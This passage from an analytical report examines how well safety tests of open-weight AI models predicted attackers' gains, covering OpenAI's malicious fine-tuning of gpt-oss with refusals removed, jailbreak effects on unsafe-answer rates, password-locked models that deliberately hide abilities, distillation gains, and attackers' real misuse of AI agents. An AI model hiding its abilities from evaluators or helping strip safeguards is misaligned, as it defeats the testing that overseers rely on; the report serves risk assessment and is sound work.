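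SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. The scores come from the same summary of the study by Wallace and colleagues. The researchers used Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial search product apparently built on DeepSeek's R1, to estimate how well R1 does with browsing.

| Model | Virology troubleshooting | Human pathogens | Molecular biology | World-class biology |
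|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, refusals removed | 42.2 | 48.7 | 47.9 | 42.0 |
| Browsing added | 38.2 | 54.2 | 48.5 | 49.6 |
| Further biology training | 36.4 | 53.6 | 48.8 | 47.9 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 43.0 | 26.7 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 44.8 | 50.6 | 44.3 | 43.1 |
| o3, helpful-only, with browsing | – | 49.0 | 47.5 | 54.8 |

After the further biology training, the model scored lower on three of these four tests. The drops are small enough to be due to chance. The virology test, for example, has only 101 questions, so a single score near 40 per cent has a standard error of about five points. These results give no sign that the specialist training made the model better at biology in general.

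Wallace and colleagues write that the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about 3 to 5 points better on average than R1 with browsing. That matches three of the columns, but on virology troubleshooting the fine-tuned model did 8 points worse. SecureBio also tried longer design tasks and questioned the models by hand. According to OpenAI, SecureBio found the fine-tuned model generally better than R1 without fine-tuning, but less reliable and thorough than o3.

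OpenAI had already judged the released version of gpt-oss to be below its thresholds. Its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach the "High" threshold in biology or hacking even after malicious fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological capability available from open-weight models but would not substantially advance it.

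The comparison behind that second conclusion is uneven, because gpt-oss had fine-tuning and a browser and the other open-weight models had neither. The jailbreaks may also have reduced the other models' accuracy, as they did in the experiments on the jailbreak tax. Both differences make gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to the other models than it is, which strengthens the conclusion that it added little. They also mean that the worst case for R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 was not measured, so a later developer who judges a release against those models' published scores would be using too low a baseline.

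### Scores in hacking

Fine-tuning helped less in hacking. OpenAI ran each challenge 16 times and reported pass@12, the estimated chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. On the professional-level challenges, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored 3 percentage points below o3. The fine-tuned model did slightly better than the released version, but the difference was within the margin of error.

A harder test used five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker has to find several weaknesses and exploit them in sequence. No model completed any of them without help. OpenAI reports in the model card that hints led to no successes, while Wallace and colleagues imply that there were some. They tested a near-final version of gpt-oss instead of the released one, which could explain the difference.

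Wallace and colleagues then tried other ways of raising the scores. They trained gpt-oss to imitate successful solutions by a forerunner of o3, had it propose several actions at each step and choose the best, and allowed it more attempts. They report that none of these methods added more than four percentage points or raised the model to o3's level.

They also estimated how many attempts gpt-oss would need to solve 75 per cent of the professional challenges. Because a model that fails once often fails again in the same way, they added a term to the simple pass@k formula:

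pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α).

p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α allows for the similarity between attempts. This is the ordinary formula when α is 1, but each further attempt counts for less if α is smaller. If α were 0.5, 100 attempts would be equivalent to only 10 independent ones. The fitted curve reaches 75 per cent at 367 attempts. This is an extrapolation, and the researchers write elsewhere that even 50 per cent would take hundreds of attempts, so the figure is useful only as an order of magnitude. They think that well-resourced attackers could make that many attempts when searching open-source code for flaws, but that the number would probably deter anyone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

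Hacking improved so little because the two steps that had helped most in biology added almost nothing. The released model never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after training with a browser, it did not try to browse in 74 per cent of cases, and browsing turned up something useful only 4 per cent of the time.

In most of the remaining failures, the model wasted time on slow commands, misread tool output, abandoned promising approaches or guessed answers. These errors had little to do with security knowledge. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent before the experiment, and Wallace's team were not surprised that practice on hacking challenges did not fix these errors.

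### What the researchers may have missed

OpenAI searched harder than most attackers could, so its result is a better guide to the worst case than anything published about the models of 2024. But the search was limited, and Wallace and colleagues give three reasons why they may have fallen short of the maximum. First, their training datasets were fairly small and had gaps. The hacking set, for instance, had many cryptography puzzles but no previously unknown flaws in real software. Second, their scaffolds were basic, although other researchers had improved hacking agents by dividing the work among several copies of a model. Third, reinforcement learning mainly improves reasoning, while many harmful abilities depend on knowledge that a model would acquire in pretraining.

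OpenAI had filtered hazardous biological material out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved the weight of several biology datasets. An attacker might try to put that material back through extra pretraining. To estimate the effect of the reduction, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in the same way. After they removed both models' refusals, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. They infer that the reduction had little effect and that an attacker might gain little by reversing it. But they did not try the extra pretraining, and they still list it as a possible source of further gains.

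Majority voting, which takes the most common answer from many copies of the model, did not improve the biology scores.

Before the release, OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to examine the method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates dangerous abilities in AI models. According to OpenAI, the reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers marked as highly urgent.

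In October 2025 METR published its own account of the review. It had made 17 of the recommendations and marked six as highly urgent:

| What METR asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| More checks on ProtocolQA | Fixed a version that had overstated scores and tested all the models again |
| Training data more like ProtocolQA | Added the protocols with errors inserted by o3 |
| Results for larger amounts of computing per task | Published them for some tests |
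| A clearer description of the attacker's money, skill and data | Added one to the paper |
| Refusal figures from before and after fine-tuning | Showed results with only the refusals removed |
| Clear criteria for the "High" threshold | Explained why it used ProtocolQA, but published no criteria |

METR counted the first five as done and the last as partly done. Without the two changes to ProtocolQA, OpenAI would have published inflated scores on its most important biology test and trained the model less well for it.

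ProtocolQA was important because it was the only one of the four biology tests OpenAI used at the time on which o3 had not already beaten the experts. Much of the case for placing o3, and therefore gpt-oss, below "High" depended on the models' weakness at finding errors in protocols. One recommendation was to stop using ProtocolQA for this purpose because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI rejected this, saying that removing the test would leave a major gap.

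OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not disclose them, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Outsiders therefore know that the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored 28 per cent on ProtocolQA, but not how far that is from the "High" threshold. A gain of three points might leave the model far below the threshold or bring it close.

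The review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 working days using data it could obtain, and it first showed the reviewers results for o4-mini instead of gpt-oss. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or judge whether OpenAI should release it. It also had no mandate to consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. One of METR's examples is a biology start-up that retrains the model at great expense for its own purposes, then publishes the new weights for others to build on. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR reports that the approval process did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI made it remove a reference to an earlier draft of the paper.

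OpenAI also declined a request to rerun all the tests with a scaffold that picks the best of several attempts, because it expected little benefit. OpenAI may be right, but one of the study's acknowledged weaknesses remains.

### Experiments with deliberately hidden abilities

The small gains from the last round of training could mean either that gpt-oss had little untapped ability left or that the training failed to bring it out. The password-locked models of Greenblatt and colleagues help to distinguish these explanations, because the researchers had hidden the abilities themselves and so knew how much there was to recover.

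The researchers hid abilities in programming, mathematics, finding faults in code and answering multiple-choice questions. In the first three, four good demonstrations worked almost as well as 512. Multiple-choice questions needed far more examples, perhaps because a single letter carries much less information than a long answer and is easier to memorise. Training on one type of problem also restored performance on other types, and could unlock abilities that the researchers had hidden behind a different password.

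When the demonstrations came from a weaker model and contained many mistakes, the locked model improved but often stayed well below its true ability, however many demonstrations it received. Even good demonstrations did not fully restore its ability to find faults in code, possibly because the researchers had originally trained that skill by reinforcement learning. When good demonstrations were missing but a grader could recognise a good answer, simple reinforcement learning usually recovered most of the ability. This required the model to produce some reasonable answers at the start, because otherwise there was nothing to reinforce.

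Prompting is less dependable than fine-tuning. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) describes a way of hiding abilities that is harder to undo than an ordinary password lock. On multiple-choice questions, better prompts recovered the hidden ability from models with either lock. In programming, only fine-tuning recovered it from models with the harder lock. Steering, which means altering a model's internal signals while it runs, failed even on the multiple-choice questions. Combining methods seemed to work better than using one alone, and the researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever testers can use it.

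For the 2024 assessments, these findings suggest that prompt-only tests are more reliable for multiple-choice knowledge than for long tasks such as writing an exploit. Google's weapons-knowledge questions for Gemma 2 would then be more reliable than its hacking tests. The comparison is loose because Google had no reason to hide anything and an ordinary model's abilities are not deliberately locked.

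OpenAI trained gpt-oss with both specialist data and reinforcement learning, which would probably have brought out any hidden ability, at least in areas that the data covered. The jump from 0 to 62.5 per cent on Gryphon Free Response is what we would expect if training had released a hidden ability. The slow progress on laboratory protocols looks more like a real limit, although errors generated by o3 may be poor practice for the errors that scientists make.

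Neither experiment with hidden abilities can show how much an attacker could add to a model. In both, a perfect score means recovering all of the ability the researchers had hidden, which makes the model no better than it was before the ability was hidden. Greenblatt and colleagues state that eliciting abilities by fine-tuning does not help estimate the gains from tools, scaffolds or very large training runs that teach something new. A tester has to measure those gains directly, by giving the model the tools and the training.

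### Would the models of 2023 and 2024 have gained more?

Wallace and colleagues tested no models from 2023 or 2024, so any conclusion about Llama 3.1 or Gemma 2 is an inference from their results. The parts of the gain apply differently to those older models.

The effect of removing refusals is the easiest to apply to older models. On openly harmful questions, the released gpt-oss scored zero and the version without refusals scored above the experts. The safety gap study found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 405B. The benefit of browsing is harder to apply to older models because it depends on how well a model uses tools, and many open-weight models from 2023 used them badly.

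The effect of training for a dangerous skill is the most uncertain. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss with extensive reinforcement learning on a broad range of tasks before the experiment, so the researchers expected only limited improvements in particular subjects. The models that Meta and Google assessed in 2024 had not had comparable training in long reasoning and tool use, so they may have had much more to gain from further training. If so, the two points that OpenAI's specialist biology training added would be a poor estimate for them.

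There are also reasons to expect a smaller gain. Reinforcement learning rewards success, so it has little to reward when a weak model almost never succeeds at hard tasks. In small attempts with older models, self-training gave Qwen2.5-Coder little or no improvement in hacking, and about $20 of extra training on virology papers did not noticeably help Llama 2. But these attempts cost tens of dollars, while OpenAI's attacker had over a million, so they are weak evidence of what a serious effort would have achieved.

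The gain from fine-tuning also depends on when the attack happens. In mid-2024, an attacker with Llama 3.1 could not have bought the training system that OpenAI used a year later, but could have kept the weights and waited. Later work on training older models to reason gives more direct evidence about the gains from waiting than gpt-oss can.

### Fine-tuning tests since gpt-oss

Calls for such tests have become common since 2025. The UK AI Security Institute recommends full-access audits, in which auditors receive the weights and can modify the model as well as prompt it. It calls worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning "a crucial step for open-weight releases". Its technical staff consider these audits one of the two most important ways to manage the risks, along with filtering harmful material out of the training data.

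Tse and colleagues adopted a similar rule in November 2026. They call these tests a necessary step, and their framework allows an unrestricted release only if maliciously fine-tuned versions also pose an acceptable risk. They want developers to repeat the affected tests after any material change to the training data, training methods or the model's ability to use tools.

It is harder to establish whether developers have run such tests. Casper and colleagues knew of no leading open-weight model apart from gpt-oss whose developer had published pre-release tests of this kind. Their paper appeared in 2026 but discusses 2025 as the major year for open models, so their finding may not hold for every later model.

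Z.AI's GLM-5.3 would be an obvious candidate for a repeat of OpenAI's experiment, since Z.AI helped write the framework. According to Tse and colleagues, the company gave the model first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group and to users of its online service, and published the weights only after completing safety evaluations. They do not say in that account whether the evaluations included malicious fine-tuning. No developer of a 2026 release is therefore confirmed to have published a repeat of the experiment, but no complete survey rules one out.

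Cost and the lack of a standard method are likely obstacles. OpenAI lacked the capacity to fine-tune every model it used for comparison, and a smaller developer may not have a seven-figure budget for a safety test or specialists to prepare the data. Casper and colleagues cite two public toolkits for testing modified models, one of them from the safety gap study, but note that neither covers the full range of modifications. They also warn that without common tests, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that withstand the few attacks a tester happens to try.

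## How far did later methods improve the same weights?

Anyone who downloaded an open-weight model in 2024 could keep a copy and retrain it when better methods appeared. One such method came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes how it trained a model, R1, to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek also used R1's output to retrain smaller models that Meta and Alibaba had released in 2024. Comparing those models before and after retraining shows how much their weights could still be improved.

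### Llama and Qwen before and after retraining

DeepSeek used distillation, which trains a student model to imitate the output of a stronger teacher. It collected about 800,000 examples, of which about 600,000 were worked solutions to problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic. For each problem, it generated several solutions and kept only the correct ones. It then trained the students on the full set of examples two or three times, with no reinforcement learning afterwards.

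DeepSeek compared the distilled models with closed ones such as GPT-4o, but not with the original chat versions of the same weights. The chat versions' scores come from *Llama-Nemotron* (NVIDIA, 2025) for Llama 3.3 70B and *Thinking with DistilQwen* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) for Qwen2.5 32B. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on AIME 2024 (a mathematics competition for American high-school students), MATH-500 (500 difficult mathematics problems) and GPQA Diamond (PhD-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology).

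| Test | Llama 3.3 70B, chat | Llama 3.3 70B, distilled | Qwen2.5 32B, chat | Qwen2.5 32B, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 25.8 | 70.0 | 16.7 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 | 73.8 | 94.5 | 81.4 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.5 | 65.2 | 45.5 | 62.1 |

DeepSeek started from the Llama chat model in the table. For Qwen, it started from the pretrained base model, which Alibaba had also used to make its chat version. The Qwen comparison is therefore between two ways of further training the same base model.

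DeepSeek and NVIDIA used different test settings. DeepSeek averaged 64 attempts per question on AIME and GPQA, with some randomness in each answer, while NVIDIA removed the randomness when it tested models without extended reasoning. Such choices can move a score by several points. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, scored 73.8 on MATH-500 in DeepSeek's tests and 69.6 in NVIDIA's. AIME has only 30 problems, and *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) found that single runs of the distilled Qwen model scored from 60 to 80. The gains of 44 and 56 points on AIME are too large for settings or chance to explain, and the gains of about 15 points on GPQA probably are too.

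Improvement in coding is harder to measure. The distilled models scored about 57 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, but NVIDIA gives no score for the original Llama 3.3, and Cai and colleagues used an older set of problems. Two other retrained models have comparable scores from before and after retraining. Cai and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5 32B on about 105,000 of R1's solutions, and its score on the older set rose from 47.3 to 66.0. NVIDIA retrained Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had released in July 2024, and raised its coding score from 11.8 to 46.6. The same model's GPQA score rose from 25.3, about what guessing would achieve, to 54.1.

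Distillation also made the Llama 70B model worse at following detailed instructions, and its score on a standard test fell from 92.1 to 85.1. That decline might not matter to an attacker who wants solutions to hard problems.

Meta's assessment had concentrated on larger models, including Llama 3.1 405B. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists a GPQA score of 51.1 for that model as released, well below the distilled 70B model's 65.2. NVIDIA later retrained a compressed version of the 405B model with distillation and reinforcement learning, and it beat R1's score of 71.5. The main reinforcement learning stage took about 140,000 GPU-hours. At $2 to $4.50 an hour, that stage would cost roughly $280,000 to $630,000, less than the seven-figure budget of OpenAI's simulated attacker, although the earlier stages cost extra.

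Larger datasets raised scores further, but by much less. *1.4 Million Open-Source Distilled Reasoning Dataset to Empower Large Language Model Training* (2025) describes another retraining of Qwen2.5 32B, which beat DeepSeek's version by 2.2 points on GPQA and 1.9 on coding. Coding may have had more room to improve than science. When NVIDIA increased its coding data from 25,000 to 736,000 examples, scores were still rising at the largest size.

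### Smaller gains in hacking

General benchmarks show that the weights had room to improve, but not that this extended to dangerous tasks. The best evidence on hacking comes from *Cyber-Zero*, in which Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models as hacking agents. They started from thousands of public write-ups by competitors explaining how they solved capture-the-flag challenges. One copy of DeepSeek's V3 (an updated version from March 2025) played the competitor, and another used the write-up to imitate the computer's responses. The researchers excluded write-ups from the competitions used in their tests and trained the Qwen models on 9,464 of the resulting transcripts.

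They tested each model before and after training, with the same scaffold and one attempt per challenge. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages. Qwen3 is the next generation of Alibaba's models, released in 2025.

| Model | High-school level, of 91 | University level, of 192 | Professional level (Cybench), of 40 | Total, of 323 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, original | 40 | 6 | 2 | 48 |
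| Qwen2.5 14B, trained | 62 | 14 | 7 | 83 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, original | 62 | 9 | 4 | 75 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, trained | 65 | 19 | 6 | 90 |
| Qwen3 32B, original | 60 | 9 | 2 | 71 |
| Qwen3 32B, trained | 75 | 26 | 7 | 108 |

Training helped the 14B model a great deal. The 32B model solved only 15 more challenges after training, some of which could be due to chance, and it still failed 34 of the 40 professional ones. A tester who had predicted the 32B model's hacking gain from its jump in mathematics would have greatly overestimated it. It is somewhat unclear which 2024 release the researchers used, because *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) lists identical starting scores under the name Qwen2.5-Coder.

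It is easier to improve a model's knowledge of security than its skill at hacking. *CyberLLMInstruct* (2025) reports that fine-tuning several models, including Llama 3.1 8B, raised their average accuracy on a 10,000-question security quiz by about 14 points.

None of these studies tested retrained models on biological or chemical weapons. GPQA includes biology, but its questions concern science in general. DeepSeek's V3 chat model and R1 give a hint of what to expect, since DeepSeek made both from the same base weights, which it published in December 2024. R1 scored 79.8 on AIME against V3's 39.2, but their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, were much closer, at 90.8 and 88.5. Training a model to reason seems to help it use what it knows much more than it adds new facts. Scores on tests that ask a model to recognise a fact about pathogens, like Google's for Gemma 2, might therefore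 have changed little. Models might have improved more at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, which takes more reasoning, but this is a guess.

R1, the stronger of the two models, was also easier to misuse. Without DeepSeek's external filters, V3 gave unsafe responses to 17.6 per cent of the company's test questions and R1 to 25.2 per cent. When the questions included jailbreaks, the figures were 36.4 per cent for V3 and 85.9 per cent for R1.

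### Ability from the weights and ability from a teacher

Distillation may improve a model by bringing out an ability the student already had from pretraining, or by passing on something only the teacher could do. DeepSeek ran an experiment that helps to separate these effects. It trained the Qwen2.5 32B base model by reinforcement learning, with no teacher to imitate, for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, coding and science problems.

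| Version of Qwen2.5 32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's chat version | 16.7 | 81.4 | 45.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, no teacher | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| Distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Share of the gain reached without a teacher | 54% | 79% | 57% |

At least half of the improvement was therefore available without a stronger model as a teacher. The share that came from latent ability, meaning ability already in the weights, could be higher, because the teacher's examples may also have brought out skills that reinforcement learning had missed. But reinforcement learning still needed a large supply of problems and a reliable way to check the answers, and some of what the model learned from it may have been new.

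Qwen2.5's pretraining data might already have contained long solutions written by reasoning models, so DeepSeek also tested reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math 7B. Alibaba had released that model in August 2024, a month before OpenAI introduced o1, the first reasoning model, so its pretraining data could not have contained such solutions. Reinforcement learning raised its AIME 2024 score to 22.3, compared with 7.9 for Alibaba's chat version. The effect was smaller than in the 32B model.

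DeepSeek's own base model made the largest gain without a teacher. Reinforcement learning alone raised its AIME score from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and DeepSeek puts the cost at about $202,000 in rented computing. In DeepSeek's early trials with smaller models, including one with seven billion parameters, the method brought no meaningful improvement on AIME.

The evidence on latent ability is less clear for hacking. Zhuo and colleagues relied on human write-ups and a stronger model. Wei and colleagues used neither, and report that Qwen2.5-Coder did consistently better on test challenges after training on 33 of its own successes. However, their failure counts show no gain in a single attempt. The two efforts differed greatly in scale, so comparing them does not show how much of Zhuo and colleagues' gain was already in the weights.

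### What a tester in 2024 could have known

Whether a tester was at fault depends partly on the source of the gain. Meta could not have distilled R1 into Llama 3 in July 2024 because R1 did not exist, so a test that missed this part of the gain was not careless. Testers could more reasonably be expected to find latent ability, but the tools of the time were inadequate. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised GPT-4o's AIME score only from 9.3 to 13.4 per cent. Reinforcement learning on the scale that worked would have been a research project in itself, with no published method to follow.

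DeepSeek, by contrast, released V3 only weeks before R1, so it probably already had most or all of the training method when it published the base weights. If it had tested V3 for dangerous abilities, it could have included a version trained with that method.

None of this matters to someone who holds the weights. The distilled Llama model answers 65 per cent of the GPQA questions whether the ability came from Meta's pretraining or from DeepSeek's examples. A(B), the best score an attacker can reach within budget B, rises as soon as somebody publishes a useful teacher or dataset. It rises again when somebody publishes the finished model, which the attacker can use at almost no cost.

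### Measuring later gains in training compute

Researchers had warned of such gains before Meta and Google ran their 2024 tests. In December 2023, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed methods for improving a model after its initial training, including tools, prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning. A gain of ten points means different things on different tests, so they converted each gain into the extra pretraining that would have produced it. Their unit is the compute-equivalent gain:

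CEG = C′ / C,

where C is the computing used to train the model, and C′ is the computing that a model without the improvement would need to reach the same score. Suppose that a new method raises a model's score from 50 to 65. If the developer would otherwise have had to train with five times as much computing to reach 65, the gain is 5.

In one of their real examples, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each mathematical word problem, and a second model, trained to spot correct solutions, picked the best. Together they beat a 175-billion-parameter model that answered directly. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much computing to train, so the gain was equivalent to increasing training computing more than 26-fold. Training the second model took about 0.05 per cent as much computing as the original training, but each answer then took about 200 times as much computing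 to produce.

Most of the methods that Davidson and colleagues reviewed had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training. The review included early forms of both methods that DeepSeek later used. Training a model on a stronger model's outputs had a gain of about 10, and training a model on its own checked solutions to coding puzzles had a gain above 22. Davidson and colleagues noted that using a stronger model's outputs cannot improve the largest existing models, because no better model exists to supply them.

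The hacking results give an example with 2024 weights. After hacking training, the Qwen2.5 14B model solved 83 challenges, while the original 32B model solved 75. If Alibaba pretrained both on the same amount of text, the 32B model took a little over twice as much compute, so the gain from hacking training was equivalent to more than doubling the 14B model's pretraining compute.

The same calculation for Llama shows a weakness of the unit. The distilled 70B model beat the original 405B model on GPQA, which suggests a gain of at least 6 if Meta used similar amounts of text for both. But the original 70B model had already scored 50.5, close to the 405B model's 51.1. When extra computing barely raises a score, almost any improvement looks equivalent to a huge increase in computing. Davidson and colleagues warn about this problem, and also warn that researchers tend to publish results on the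 tests where their methods do best. They ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. They also expected the gains from combined methods to be smaller than the product of the separate gains.

### How large a safety margin?

Testers can leave a margin for future methods. Davidson and colleagues advised developers to test with the best methods available, treat the result as a lower bound, and take precautions at a lower level of ability than the one they consider dangerous, a gap they called a safety buffer. One way to create this buffer is to lower the test performance that triggers precautions. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, by their account, a model passed a task if it succeeded 10 per cent of the time, and met the danger threshold if it passed half of the tasks.

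They thought a smaller buffer might be enough for a developer who can monitor and restrict a model's use. For open weights, the buffer has to cover the gains from every method that appears while the weights remain useful.

The warning came seven months before Meta released Llama 3.1, and Meta's researchers had named fine-tuning and better scaffolds as ways to raise their hacking scores. The direction of the error was therefore predictable in 2024, but its size was not. In the invented example from the start of this report, an attacker could reach 55 of 100 laboratory problems, and the danger line was 80. Adding the 15 points that Llama 3.3 70B gained on GPQA would bring the total to 70, still below the line, but adding the 44 points it gained on AIME would bring it to 99. A safety margin wide enough to cover a 44-point gain would have blocked many releases that turned out to be harmless,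 and the hacking results suggest that for some skills even 15 points would have been more than was needed.

A tester could have narrowed the range by choosing a compute-equivalent gain in advance, say 10, and estimating how a model trained with ten times the compute would score. For a small model, the scores of larger models in the same family provide a rough estimate. For the largest model in a family, the tester would have to extrapolate, and the gains in reasoning after 2024 did not follow the trend set by larger chat models.

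The margin may also need to shrink over time. Developers now do much of this training themselves before release, which leaves less for others to add. Wallace and colleagues found that fine-tuning gpt-oss, which OpenAI had already trained extensively as an agent, did little to improve its hacking.

### Would an attacker bother with old weights?

The main argument against worrying about improved old weights is that an attacker can download a better model. On the day DeepSeek published its distilled models, it also published R1, which beat both of them on all the tests discussed here. Later models were much further ahead. The trained Qwen2.5 32B model solved 15 per cent of the Cybench challenges. In July 2026, according to *Beyond Success Rate*, DeepSeek's v4 Flash solved 76 per cent of them with a spending limit of $0.80 and 86 per cent with a limit of $2.10. The scaffolds and settings differ,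 but not enough to explain the gap. By then, an attacker had little reason to spend money improving a model from 2024.

The argument is weaker for the first months after a release. The original Qwen3 32B model did no better at hacking than the original Qwen2.5 32B, and moved ahead only after both had the same training. A newer model may also be too large for the attacker's hardware. R1 has 671 billion parameters, nearly ten times as many as the distilled Llama model, so distillation made much of R1's ability available to people who could not run R1 itself.

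A newer closed model is also an unreliable substitute, because it may refuse the task. In the same tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused 90.6 per cent of attempts and solved 9.4 per cent of the challenges, while GPT-5.5 solved 94.1 per cent. If future open-weight models had safeguards that were hard to remove, or if developers stopped publishing their strongest weights, older open-weight models without such safeguards would stay useful for longer.

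Many new models are old weights with new training, so the choice between an old model and a new one can also be misleading. DeepSeek built R1 on the base model it had published as part of V3, and the distilled Llama is Meta's Llama with further training. An attacker who switched to either in early 2025 was still benefiting from a release made in 2024.

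## Did testers try as hard as realistic attackers would?

The best defence of the early tests is that testers only have to do at least as well as the would-be attackers their test represents, not find everything a set of weights could ever do. Most of those attackers have no machine-learning skill, little money and no expert to ask, and few could retrain Llama 3 on the output of a reasoning model.

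By that standard, Meta's tests favored the attacker in some ways. Its planning teams could search hundreds of scientific papers that Meta had loaded for them, while a lone attacker would have had to find the papers and build the search system. Half the volunteers in its hacking study were experts in offensive security, and its phishing test used helpful-only versions. Meta also tested its 405-billion-parameter model, which needs a server with several expensive processors. People who run models themselves mostly choose much smaller ones. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint study with the internet-scanning company Censys, examined about 175,000 self-hosted model servers that their owners had left open to the internet and found that the most common model size was 8 to 14 billion parameters. On this view, the tests overestimated what a typical attacker could do, and a verdict of "low risk"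 was cautious.

### When a stronger team gives an upper bound

Redwood Research's essay on elicitation, by Josh Clymer, turns this defence into an argument. A developer cannot test every possible attacker, so it substitutes a red team that is at least as dangerous as the people it represents. If the red team cannot get the model to do a harmful task, the attackers presumably can't either. Spelled out, the argument needs four conditions:

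1. The red team puts in at least as much work as the attackers.
2. Its members are at least as skilled.
3. It can use every tool and method that the attackers can use.
4. The model and the methods available for using it do not change after the test.

When all four conditions hold, the attackers' best score can't be higher than the red team's. Checking the first two mainly means comparing the red team's labour and skill with the attackers', as in Clymer's example of 100 contractors standing in for lone terrorists.

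Attackers' methods change, but the developer of a closed model can repeat the test and restrict the model. When outsiders publish a better scaffold, the red team can download it too, so the team keeps up with lone terrorists without having to match the scaffold's inventors.

The publisher of open weights has no such remedy. A red team in July 2024 might have matched the lone terrorists of that time, but those in 2026 can use the same release. To set an upper bound on what they could do with it, the red team would have had to anticipate two years of work by the whole research community. Another option, which Clymer suggests, is to forecast improvements, but a forecast made in 2024 would have had to span a very wide range.

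The argument also applies only to tests in which the testers try to get the highest score they can. Meta did this in its ransomware test, but in its two uplift studies it recruited people of various skill levels and compared groups or totals. Such a study estimates how much a typical participant gains, which can be far below what the most capable 1% would gain, so even a perfect study of novices does not set an upper bound on how much a novice could gain.

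### Four kinds of attacker

Clymer's comparison of labour and skill gives different results for different attackers. Security companies and AI developers have published a lot of evidence on how attackers work, mostly from 2025 and 2026. Those attackers had better models than anyone had in 2024, so their successes are a poor guide to what Llama 3 could do, but their methods show what a realistic test would have to imitate.

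Of the realistic attackers, the early tests best matched the lone novice. Meta's low-skill planning teams had search tools at least as good as most novices would have had. Novices still get limited results with much newer models. In *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, Biasini (2026) analysed prompt logs that the security group Cisco Talos had collected from attackers' machines, and found that unskilled attackers made malicious programs that technically worked but had few functions and that the attackers could do little to improve. The main advantage a novice in 2024 may have had over Meta's planning teams was a model that did not refuse.

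A skilled individual attacker is harder for testers to match. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) describes VoidLink, a set of hacking tools so well built that analysts first took it for the work of a team. In fact, one developer with deep security knowledge had made it with a commercial AI coding agent. The developer wrote detailed specifications, and the agent implemented and tested them in stages, producing more than 88,000 lines of code in under a week. Meta's expert volunteers may have had comparable skill, but they had one hour with the model and had to copy text to and from a chat window. Nobody in 2024 had a coding agent this good, so Meta could not have run the same exercise. Even so, its study measured something very different from what a skilled person can do without those limits.

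Criminal groups also have more people and many more targets. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attackers who used Claude, the company's closed model. One suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters used ten rented machines to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and access keys. Others stole their victims' keys to AI services and used them to run further attacks, so the victims paid for the computing.

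State groups can also practise in private. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had AI agents test its malware against security software and rebuild it until it went undetected. A Chinese-speaking group, which included two undergraduates, tested attack code on laboratory copies of security products. One of its automated workflows identified more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. No assessment before 2025 simulated an attacker of this kind. OpenAI's later assessment of gpt-oss, which simulated an attacker with a seven-figure budget, came closer.

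| Attacker | Typical resources | Closest test before 2025 | What the test lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | Spare time, little money, other people's downloads | Meta's low-skill planning teams and hacking novices | Time; possibly a model without refusals |
| Skilled individual | Weeks or months, some money, agents | Meta's hacking experts | Time, a scaffold, repeated attempts |
| Criminal group | Several specialists, stolen computing, many targets | Meta's ransomware agent | A better scaffold, specialists, far more attempts |
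| State | Salaried teams, laboratories, years | None | Nearly everything |

The gap in the last row matters less than it seems for marginal risk. A state already has experts and can obtain closed models or train its own, so an open-weight release probably adds little to what it can do. A skilled individual has fewer alternatives, so the weakness of the early tests matters most for this attacker out of the four.

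The defence also assumes that unskilled attackers are much less dangerous, but the evidence on this looks contradictory. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) gave a risk score to each of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking. An account holder's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounted for about 8 per cent of its variation. Biasini, by contrast, concluded that skill largely determines what an attacker achieves with AI.

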